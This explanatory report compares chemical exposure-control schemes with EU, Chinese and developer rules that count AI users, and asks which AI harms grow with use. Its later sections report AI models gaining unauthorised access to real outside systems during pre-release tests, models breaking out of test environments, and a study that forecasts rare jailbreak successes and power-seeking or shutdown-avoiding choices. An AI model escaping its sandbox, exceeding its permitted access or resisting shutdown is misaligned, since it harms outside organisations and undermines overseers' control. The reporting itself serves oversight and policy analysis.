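|---|---|---|
| Citox as used now | Group C, EP3 | 3 |
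| A similar liquid without the warning of respiratory irritation | Group B, EP3 | 2 |
| A medium-volatility liquid with only group A warnings | Group A, EP3 | 1 |
| A group C liquid with low volatility at 50 °C | Group C, EP2 | 2 |
| Colbium as used now | Group B, EP3 | 2 |
| Colbium as granules (medium dustiness) | Group B, EP3 | 2 |
| Colbium as pellets (low dustiness) | Group B, EP2 | 1 |
| An equally dusty pigment with only group A warnings | Group A, EP3 | 2 |

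Citox needs containment instead of extraction because of a single warning, H335. The schemes that Scheffers and colleagues compared rate the seriousness of that warning differently, so one disputed judgement could greatly change the equipment costs for a firm choosing between two solvents.

A less volatile replacement for citox would be harder to find. It would have to boil at 300 °C or above to count as low volatility in a reactor at 50 °C under HSE's process-temperature rule. Cooling the reactor wouldn't help much either, because citox counts as low volatility only below about 17 °C.

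Pellets would lower the printer's required control by one level, but the ink needs a fine powder. Granules would not lower it, because medium and high dustiness are in the same band for kilograms. The less hazardous pigment would not lower it either, though the derived table would have allowed general ventilation for that pigment. The results differ because dusty solids and volatile liquids share a column. Pelletising helps most at firms that handle tonnes, where it lowers the control required for a group B powder from containment to general ventilation.

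A firm could also accept more hazard in exchange for less exposure. A low-volatility group D liquid, used by the litre, needs containment, as citox does. The booklet advises against such exchanges in general but doesn't explain why. One good reason is that the lower exposure depends on conditions that can change, such as temperature, and the liquid is still more toxic if something goes wrong.

### Small changes at the edge of a band

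Broad bands make the matrix easy to use, but a small difference in an input can change the control if it crosses the edge of a band. Suppose a firm uses cubic metres of a group C liquid at room temperature. If the liquid boils at 151 °C, its volatility is low and the firm needs engineering control. At 149 °C, its volatility is medium and the firm needs specialist advice. The two liquids' vapour pressures differ by about 7% under HSE's formula. The formula for the matrix would have raised the control by one level, and HSE's precautionary change adds another.

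Moving from low to medium dustiness or volatility changes the control more often than moving from medium to high. Counting solids and liquids separately, there are 24 combinations of amount and hazard group from A to D. Moving from low to medium changes the control in 15 of them, while moving from medium to high changes it in 6. With Citox, heating the reactor from 50 °C to 62 °C would make the volatility high, but the matrix would still give containment.

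At the paint plant that Lee and colleagues studied, acetone, a group A liquid, was on the border between medium and high volatility. On its own, it would need general ventilation if rated medium and engineering control if rated high. Rating it high did not change the plant's overall result, because toluene in the same mixtures already required specialist advice.

Toluene shows how a single hazard warning can change the control a batch needs. It made up only 0.6% by weight of the solvents in the paint batches, but a warning of possible harm to an unborn child put it in group D, which led to specialist advice. Without that warning, toluene would have been in group C and the batches would have needed containment. Without any toluene, the most hazardous solvents would have been in group B and the batches would have needed engineering control. Lee and colleagues point out that styrene would not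 have led to specialist advice, although it had the same American exposure limit as toluene.

A change of label can therefore affect the control more than a change in the work. Moving a substance from group B to group C changes the control in 10 of the 12 cells, and the switch to GHS labels moved some vapours from B to C.

The required control can also change at the boundary between two amount bands. If large means more than 1,000 litres, as Lee and colleagues assumed, a firm that mixes 1,200 litres of a highly volatile group B liquid in one batch needs containment. If it makes two batches of 600 litres, it needs only engineering control, even if the same worker makes both on the same day.

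Rounding up twice can raise the control by two levels. A firm might be unsure whether it uses kilograms or tonnes of a group B solid, and whether the solid's dustiness is low or medium. Choosing the lower option both times gives general ventilation, and choosing the higher option both times gives containment. The firm could work out all the plausible answers before buying equipment. The doubt matters only if those answers differ, in which case measuring the air may cost less than an enclosure the firm doesn't need.

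### What the method needs

A control matrix is a grid with hazard on one side and exposure on the other. Anyone can fill in the cells by judgement, but HSE mostly calculated them, which requires three things.

HSE expresses both the hazard of a substance and the exposure from a task as a concentration in the air, so it can subtract steps on one scale from steps on the other. For example, it converts the warning "harmful if inhaled" into 0.1 to 1 mg/m³ and the task description "20 kg of fine powder" into 1 to 10 mg/m³. If the two scales measured different things, adding a hazard score to an exposure score would still produce a number, but that number would not measure how much control was missing.

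One step of hazard can offset one step of exposure only if both steps represent about the same factor. If each exposure band were a threefold step and each hazard group a tenfold step, moving up one hazard group would be equivalent to moving up about two exposure bands, and the simple sum would be wrong. The limits of the bands also have to line up. For example, HSE's printed range for EP4 under engineering control is 5 to 500 ppm, but group B's target range is 5 to 50 ppm, so part of the predicted range is acceptable and part is up to ten times too high. Under a strict reading of the selection rule, engineering control is inadequate, yet HSE's derived table allows it.

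Comparing concentrations shows how large a reduction a firm needs, but choosing equipment also requires knowing how much each type reduces exposure. The result is sensitive to these figures. Shin and Byeon assumed smaller reductions, threefold for extraction and tenfold for containment. With those figures, extraction would leave the printer's air at about 0.3 to 3 mg/m³, which is partly above the target range, so the printer would need containment. Containment would leave the lacquer maker's air at 5 to 50 ppm, ten times the target range, so that firm would need specialist advice. Engineering control would no longer appear in the calculated matrix, because extraction's threefold reduction cannot close a tenfold gap.

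## Where the number of users already triggers duties for AI models

European chemicals law already has a rough measure of reach. The EU's REACH law (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) requires more safety data from a company the more tonnes of a substance it makes or imports in a year. COSHH Essentials instead uses the amount that goes into one batch.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Data the law requires | Example of a study at this step |
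|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Annex VII | Skin allergy |
| 10 or more | Adds Annex VIII and a chemical safety report | 28-day animal study |
| 100 or more | Adds Annex IX | 90-day animal study |
| 1,000 or more | Adds Annex X | Possibly a cancer study |

The Northern Irish workplace regulator HSENI explains that the requirements are cumulative, so a company at 100 tonnes must also supply everything required at 1 and 10 tonnes. A company submits proposals before running the tests in Annexes IX and X. It must tell the regulator immediately when its volume reaches the next tonnage threshold.

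Tonnage is a crude proxy for how widely a substance is spread. It is used because manufacturers know how much solvent they sell, while nobody can count the people who touch it. A factory may use 500 tonnes of a chemical inside sealed pipes and expose almost nobody, while five tonnes of a perfume ingredient can end up on millions of people. Tonnage is also counted per company, so ten importers can bring in 9 tonnes each, 90 in total, and all stay on the lowest step.

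REACH partly corrects for this. According to a guidance note in reachonline.eu's *ANNEX VI*, the precise requirements differ "according to tonnage, use and exposure". *The Registration Process*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, states that a dossier for 1 to 10 tonnes must also describe the main uses and the significant routes of exposure.

At the lowest step, the data requirements depended on both hazard and exposure. According to HSA, substances already on the market when REACH began needed full Annex VII data only if they met certain criteria, and the rest needed only physical and chemical data. A suspected carcinogen met the criteria whatever its use, but a substance with a milder suspected hazard met them only if its uses were dispersive, as in consumer products.

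Extra tonnage, though, mostly triggers duties to learn more about the chemical. The law requires a 90-day study at 100 tonnes, even though the chemical is no more toxic than at 99. If that study finds organ damage, the supplier may have to add H373 to the label, and HSE's scheme would then put the substance in group C or above. Reach changes the control here by improving the evidence about hazard.

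### Three rules that count users

The rules below count the users of AI models or of services built on them.

| Rule | Number | What it counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 | Registered business users in the EU to whom the model is available | A presumption of high market impact, which the European Commission weighs when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk |
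| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | Designation as "very large", with duties to assess and reduce risks |
| Chinese measures on human-like AI | 1 million or 100,000 | Registered users or monthly active users | A safety assessment and a report to the provincial regulator |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text as of July 2026) gives two routes into that class. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which it is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

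The number of users matters only on the second route. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider. Five concern the model: its number of parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its capabilities on benchmarks, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The sixth is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the law presumes once it has 10,000 registered business users. The seventh is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

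The compute presumption has a stronger effect than the business-user presumption. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet the condition for being in the class, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be in it even if only ten firms buy it. Passing 10,000 business users establishes one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment. A model trained with a fifth of the compute threshold and sold to 12,000 firms is therefore only a candidate.

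The EU AI Act seems inconsistent on whether reach alone is enough for a model to count as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, suggests that a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Article 51 also refers to capabilities *or* impact. But the Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and treats reach as one way for such risks to have a significant effect on the market. Under that definition, a mediocre model that everybody uses would not qualify, so a provider designated purely for its popularity would have a decent argument against the decision.

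In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it. The Commission does not say the same of user counts, though they could still be decisive in another case.

The figure of 10,000 is also an odd measure of spread, because it counts businesses that have the model available, however little they use it. A law firm where three people use the model to draft letters counts once, and so does an app maker that passes the model on to 20 million customers. The end-user criterion could count those customers, but only if somebody registers them as users of the model.

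Once a model is in the class, the duties don't vary with reach. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* gives the text of the first two, which are to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks across the EU. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the others, monitoring and reporting serious incidents and keeping adequate cybersecurity. A provider with more users may find more risks to mitigate, but the Act has no second threshold at, for example, 100,000 businesses.

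### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services, not models, and it relies on reach far more heavily. A platform or search engine becomes "very large" when it averages at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU over six months. According to the DSA's preamble, in the version published by the Council of the EU, this is 10% of the EU's population, and the systemic risks of a service with so many users may have a disproportionate impact. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission must adjust the 45 million to stay at 10% if the population changes by 5% or more.

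The law defines who counts as a user more carefully than the AI Act does. An active recipient of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query, according to the definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*. The person doesn't need an account. Where possible, providers should count someone who uses both the website and the app as one recipient, and they may leave out bots if they can do so without tracking people. Owners of indexed websites don't count.

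On 31 August 2026 the Commission applied this to a chatbot when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web.

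The designation is based on the 159.1 million monthly recipients OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT *search*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only a fraction of ChatGPT's European users. Someone who asks the chatbot for help with a difficult letter, and never triggers a web search, isn't counted. However, the designation doesn't seem to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat side may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search.

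The way a company packages a model can therefore change which rules apply to it. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. In that case, the network would already be the regulated service. The underlying model's capabilities play no part in either case.

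Designation requires OpenAI to assess and mitigate risks including illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security. The company must also submit to independent audits, give vetted researchers access to data, and publish an archive of the advertisements it shows. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue.

Reach also counts in the risk assessment. Under the preamble, providers should consider how severe and how probable each harm is, including, for example, whether it could affect many people and whether it could be reversed. This is closer to a hazard and exposure assessment than the threshold is, but providers weigh these factors themselves, and the law has no table that converts the result into a required safeguard.

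The threshold also takes effect slowly. OpenAI's reported figure was already about 120 million in October 2025, well over twice the limit. The Commission designated the service ten months later, and the duties apply four months after that, by January 2027. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, about 55% more than a year earlier. Removal from the list is also slow, because a service must stay below 45 million for an uninterrupted year.

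### China's rules on human-like AI

China sets much lower thresholds for a narrower kind of service. Five government bodies, led by the internet regulator, issued interim measures on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July. The measures, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Han Kun (2026) gives AI companions, virtual partners and AI counselling as typical cases. The rules don't cover ordinary customer-service bots, question-answering tools or work assistants, however many people use them.

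A provider must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial internet regulator when its service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Either number is enough, so the duty applies to an app with 900,000 registered users and 120,000 monthly active users.

Providers must also assess a service before launching it, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Han Kun lists further triggers: new human-like features, major changes caused by new technology, and possible risks to national security or the public interest. The provider of a companion app therefore does one assessment before the app has any users and another when it reaches the user threshold. The second assessment is sensible because one written for a few thousand early adopters may miss problems that appear among a hundred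 thousand people, some of them lonely or unwell, although this leaves open how far harm grows with use.

The monthly user threshold in the Chinese rules is about 0.007% of China's population, while the DSA's is 10% of the EU's. The gap makes sense if the Chinese rules mainly address emotional dependence, which can seriously harm one user of a small app, while the DSA addresses effects on society as a whole.

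The Chinese rules set no user threshold for the harm they treat as most serious. No provider may offer minors a virtual intimate relationship, however few users it has. Similarly, COSHH Essentials refers anyone using a hazard group E substance to a specialist, whatever the amount.

These duties don't apply to use inside a company. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the December 2025 draft excluded in-house use and products for customers abroad. The final text still covers only products offered to the public in mainland China.

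### What the developers' own policies depend on

The safety policies of the leading AI developers begin with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, when it has no outside users.

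Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews the safety case for a model that has reached a "critical capability level" before launching it externally. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attached a deployment standard and a security standard to its thresholds. The deployment standard was mainly meant to prevent misuse. The security standard was meant to stop anyone stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and it applied whether or not the model had customers. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made regular published risk reports a central part of it.

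None of these versions sets a number of users at which safeguards get stricter. A High model with a thousand customers must pass the same test as one with a hundred million, although the evidence needed to pass it might differ. Safeguards can depend on who the users are, however. OpenAI lists trust-based access, which limits some abilities to users it has vetted, among the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's 2025 version allowed the company to offer trusted users a model with fewer safeguards, under criteria it had to set. In both cases, whether a model needs protection depends on its capability, and restricting access is one way to provide it.

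A model that only a few hundred employees can run has almost no deployment reach and would fall outside both the DSA and the Chinese measures. The developers' policies cover at least some such models, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and a model can act harmfully on its own without having customers. OpenAI's framework, for example, expressly includes agents deployed only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability.

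### A model for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not offer it to the general public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix security flaws.

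Anthropic's main reason was that the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This ability helps both people who fix flaws and people who attack through them, so the company wanted defenders to have a head start. It also wanted to develop better safeguards before making such models widely available.

Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company based the choice on a judgement about one ability and the people likely to use it, not on its formal thresholds. The number of users is a poor description of this choice, because fifty organisations that maintain operating systems and browsers are very different from fifty anonymous account holders. Their work with the model affects a large share of the world's computers through the software they repair.

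### Trigger, measure or setting

Under the DSA and the Chinese measures, the extra duty applies only once reach passes a threshold, and how far it passes the threshold makes no formal difference. ChatGPT search had more than three and a half times the required number of users when the Commission designated it, and it faces the same list of duties as a search engine with 46 million. REACH is closer to a set of bands, with four steps that are each ten times the last, but its bands determine how much evidence a company must provide.

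Annex XIII of the AI Act treats reach as a measure of impact, to be weighed with compute and capability. It is the only AI rule covered here that considers something like hazard and something like exposure in a single decision, but it gives no method for combining them. HSE expresses both hazard and exposure as concentrations, while the Commission has seven criteria in different units and decides only whether a model belongs in the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

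Developers can control a model's reach. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, so restricted access was a control that resulted from the risk assessment. In COSHH Essentials, it would be grouped with controls such as extraction hoods rather than with exposure factors such as the dustiness of a powder. Restricting access can also keep a developer below the legal user thresholds, whether or not the developer intends this. Fifty organisations are far too few to meet any of the user counts in these laws, but the AI Act's compute presumption would still apply to a model placed on the EU market for those fifty alone.

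## Which AI harms grow with the number of users

The legal user thresholds rest on the idea that a service with more users can do more harm. For some harms this is simple multiplication:

expected harmful events = users × uses per user × probability of harm per use × share not stopped

The last term is the fraction of harmful events that gets past filters, human reviewers and other safeguards. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot ten times each, one use in a billion would cause serious harm, and there are no safeguards. The expected number of harmful events is one. A filter that catches 90% of harmful events would lower the expected number to 0.1.

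An expected number of one doesn't guarantee that anything happens. If each of *n* independent uses has the same chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a billion:

| Uses | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 3 billion | 3 | 95% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

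As use grows, the chance of at least one event rises almost in proportion at first, then levels off near certainty, while the expected number of events keeps rising.

Each user's own risk does not depend on how many other people use the service. Someone who uses the chatbot 1,000 times has about a one-in-a-million chance of harm, whether there are ten thousand other users or a billion. COSHH Essentials deals with this individual risk, while the formula above gives the total for all users.

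Uses of an AI model are often not independent, because everyone shares the same model. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes one use in 10 million harmful, and otherwise no use is harmful. The average risk per use is still one in a billion, so a billion uses produce one expected harmful event. But the chance of any harm is now only about 1%, and if the flaw is there, about 100 people are harmed at once.

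User counts also don't reflect changes in how much each person uses a model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, the longer they have it. Expected harm could therefore rise even if the number of users stays flat.

### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency or of strong attachment to the chatbot. The percentages are tiny, but they represent many people. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in the month of publication.

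| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

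By August 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion ChatGPT users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a billion people used it every week and the 2025 percentages still held, about 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million signs of suicidal planning. Both assumptions are shaky, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

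Rare conditions are also hard to count. OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds all 700 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag about 1,700 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly.

These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by the model. Among 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any given week, with or without a chatbot. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but OpenAI's data don't show that. Estimating harm would require knowing how these users would have fared without ChatGPT, which may have helped some of them.

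CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes a plausible way for chatbots to cause harm, in which delusions can develop when a chatbot affirms or encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. If that happens in even a small fraction of such conversations, the number of people harmed should grow roughly in line with the number of users, since a bigger service will have more vulnerable users.

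OpenAI's closest measure of the model's own contribution is the rate of replies that fall short of the company's guidelines. It estimated that an update had cut this rate by 65% in conversations about psychosis and mania and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. A 65% cut leaves 35% of the original rate, so the number of bad replies would stay below its earlier level until use had grown almost threefold.

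Multiplying OpenAI's test results by its user numbers would not give a valid estimate of harm. The updated model complied with the guidelines in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose those conversations for being difficult and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A reply can also break the guidelines without hurting anyone, and clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

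The share of harm that safeguards don't stop may depend on the number of users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. A team that can read 1,000 flagged chats a day covers all of them when the system flags 1,000, but only a tenth when it flags 10,000. Where safeguards rely on people, harm can grow faster than use unless the company hires as fast as use grows.

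### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The formula needs a value for *p*, and ordinary testing can't measure one this small. If a developer tries 1,000 queries and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about three million failures.

A few queries may also be much riskier than the average rate suggests. Suppose one query in a million has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and all the others have none. The average is again one in a billion. A random test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss the risky ones, and even if it included one, the model would probably answer it safely.

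In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast rare harmful answers. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a query that looks safe may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every query in the test, even those that never produced a harmful answer, and track how the highest values increase as the test includes more queries.

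Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is roughly what to expect from the riskiest query in a set of 1,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large *n*:

−ln Q(*n*) = C × *n*^(−k)

The researchers fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then use the formula for a much larger *n*. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same fraction. Here is an invented example:

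1. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6.
2. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, which is a factor of 0.75.
3. For 10,000 queries, the exponent should be 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, or about one in 32,000.
4. For 100,000 queries, it should be 4.5 × 0.75 = 3.375, or about one in 2,400.

If the riskiest query in a test fails once in a million tries, a deployment 100 times larger is predicted to include a query that fails once in 2,400 tries.

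The paper also forecasts the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. When every query has its own probability, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which becomes the simpler formula above if all the probabilities are equal. In some cases this overall risk was high even though no single query was very risky, because many small chances added up.

To check the forecasts, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions. They put these to two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample size, deployment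 size and model, 72% of forecasts were that close.

That accuracy is useful for events nobody has seen, but the errors could be large. The average error across all combinations was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method had a larger average error, 2.4 powers of ten, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. For the overall chance of at least one harmful answer, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

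The method also worked when nobody was trying to extract anything. The team wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, like those a company might give a sales or medical assistant, and measured how often each led the model to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The test used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model may behave differently when it is free to act.

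Deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to hold from 1,000 queries to a billion, a factor of a million, but could not check it. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new things to do with a model. The study is good evidence that rare failures become more likely with use in a predictable way, but weaker evidence for any particular estimate at the scale of ChatGPT.

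### When one user is enough

Deliberate misuse fits the formula less well. Suppose one person in 10 million has the skill and the wish to do serious damage with a model. If users were a random sample of the population, a service with 1,000 users would have a 0.01% chance of including such a person, and one with a billion users would probably have about 100 of them.

But people who want to misuse a model look for the most useful one and sign up. If anyone can open an account, a model with 10,000 users may be as available to them as one with a billion. Who can get access then matters more than how many people have it, as with Project Glasswing.

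The victims of misuse also may not be users. A fraudster with one account can write to a million people who have never used a chatbot. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. Nobody could have foreseen that attack by counting accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These are case studies, so they don't show how misuse changes as the number of users grows. Small-scale fraud could well follow the formula, since more users probably include more petty criminals. Attacks that require rare expertise may not, because they depend on a handful of people.

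### Copies outside the developer's control

User counts become much less useful once a model's weights are outside the developer's control. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without registering. The formula still applies to the world as a whole, but the developer doesn't know how many users or uses to enter.

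The share not stopped also changes when people can run their own copies of a model. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine, and the new user can remove any safeguards that came with it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This works for a hosted service, but it can't bring back files that people have already copied.

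### Harm before release

A model can also cause harm when it has no outside users. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations during Anthropic's pre-release security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the models connected.

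Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It initially thought they were closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had played down evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that the models had concealed their actions or had goals beyond the task. One model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, although reruns suggested this was partly luck.

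If the number of users is zero, the formula predicts zero harmful events. But the incidents happened without users, in seven test runs, most of which lasted many hours. They involved a capable model, a long task and a connection to the outside world. The runs also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so the share not stopped was higher than it would be in public use.

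Anthropic then simulated similar situations to see how often its models would misbehave. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time. At 30% per run, two runs have a better than even chance of producing at least one harmful action. Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and thinks it unlikely in ordinary use, so the percentages are a poor measure of the public's risk, but they show that *p* can be very high in the wrong conditions.

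Other companies besides Anthropic were affected. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Soares reports that in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test.

### Whether EU law reaches testing

These incidents have led to a dispute over whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. In October 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office had asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies. It could open formal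 proceedings that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The argument against the Commission starts from Article 2(8) of the AI Act, quoted by Apollo Research, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this to testing aimed at a future product. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law was never written with agents escaping during tests in mind, and that it was a stretch to call an escape "putting into service". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that its main concepts presuppose that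 somebody has supplied a product.

The Commission bases its case partly on effects. An unnamed official, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), conceded that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

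In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written before the incidents, Pistillo (2025) separates two questions that this second argument conflates, which models the Act covers and when a provider's duties begin. The provider of a covered model may well have duties before release, but that doesn't settle which models are covered. A developer that later sells the model it was testing is in a different position from one that never offers it to anybody.

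Pistillo argues that the Act can still apply to models that stay inside a company once staff start using them, unless the company developed and uses them solely for scientific research. Testing before staff start using them would remain exempt. This argument faces two obstacles. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it to someone else or for the provider's own use *in the Union*, which may not cover an American company that uses its model only in the United States. The definition also refers to AI systems, while the rules for general-purpose models mention only placing them on the market.

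In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš argues that companies can't assume such models are out of scope.

On the wording alone, Scannell has the stronger argument about tests themselves. An exemption for testing would mean little if it lapsed whenever a test went wrong. The Commission has a stronger case where it can show that a company failed to assess the risks of a model it went on to sell, or was already using the model for ordinary work. Under either view, the legal question is whether the model had entered the market or gone into service, not how many users it had.

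### The case for scale and the case for capability

People who see scale of use as the main driver of risk can point first to the harms that are easiest to observe. A mediocre model that gives a million people slightly bad advice can do a great deal of damage without any single case making the news, while even a brilliant model does no harm if nobody runs it. Jones and colleagues show that small tests will miss failures that become almost certain over billions of uses. More users also bring more vulnerable people, more petty fraudsters and more attempts to get round the safeguards.

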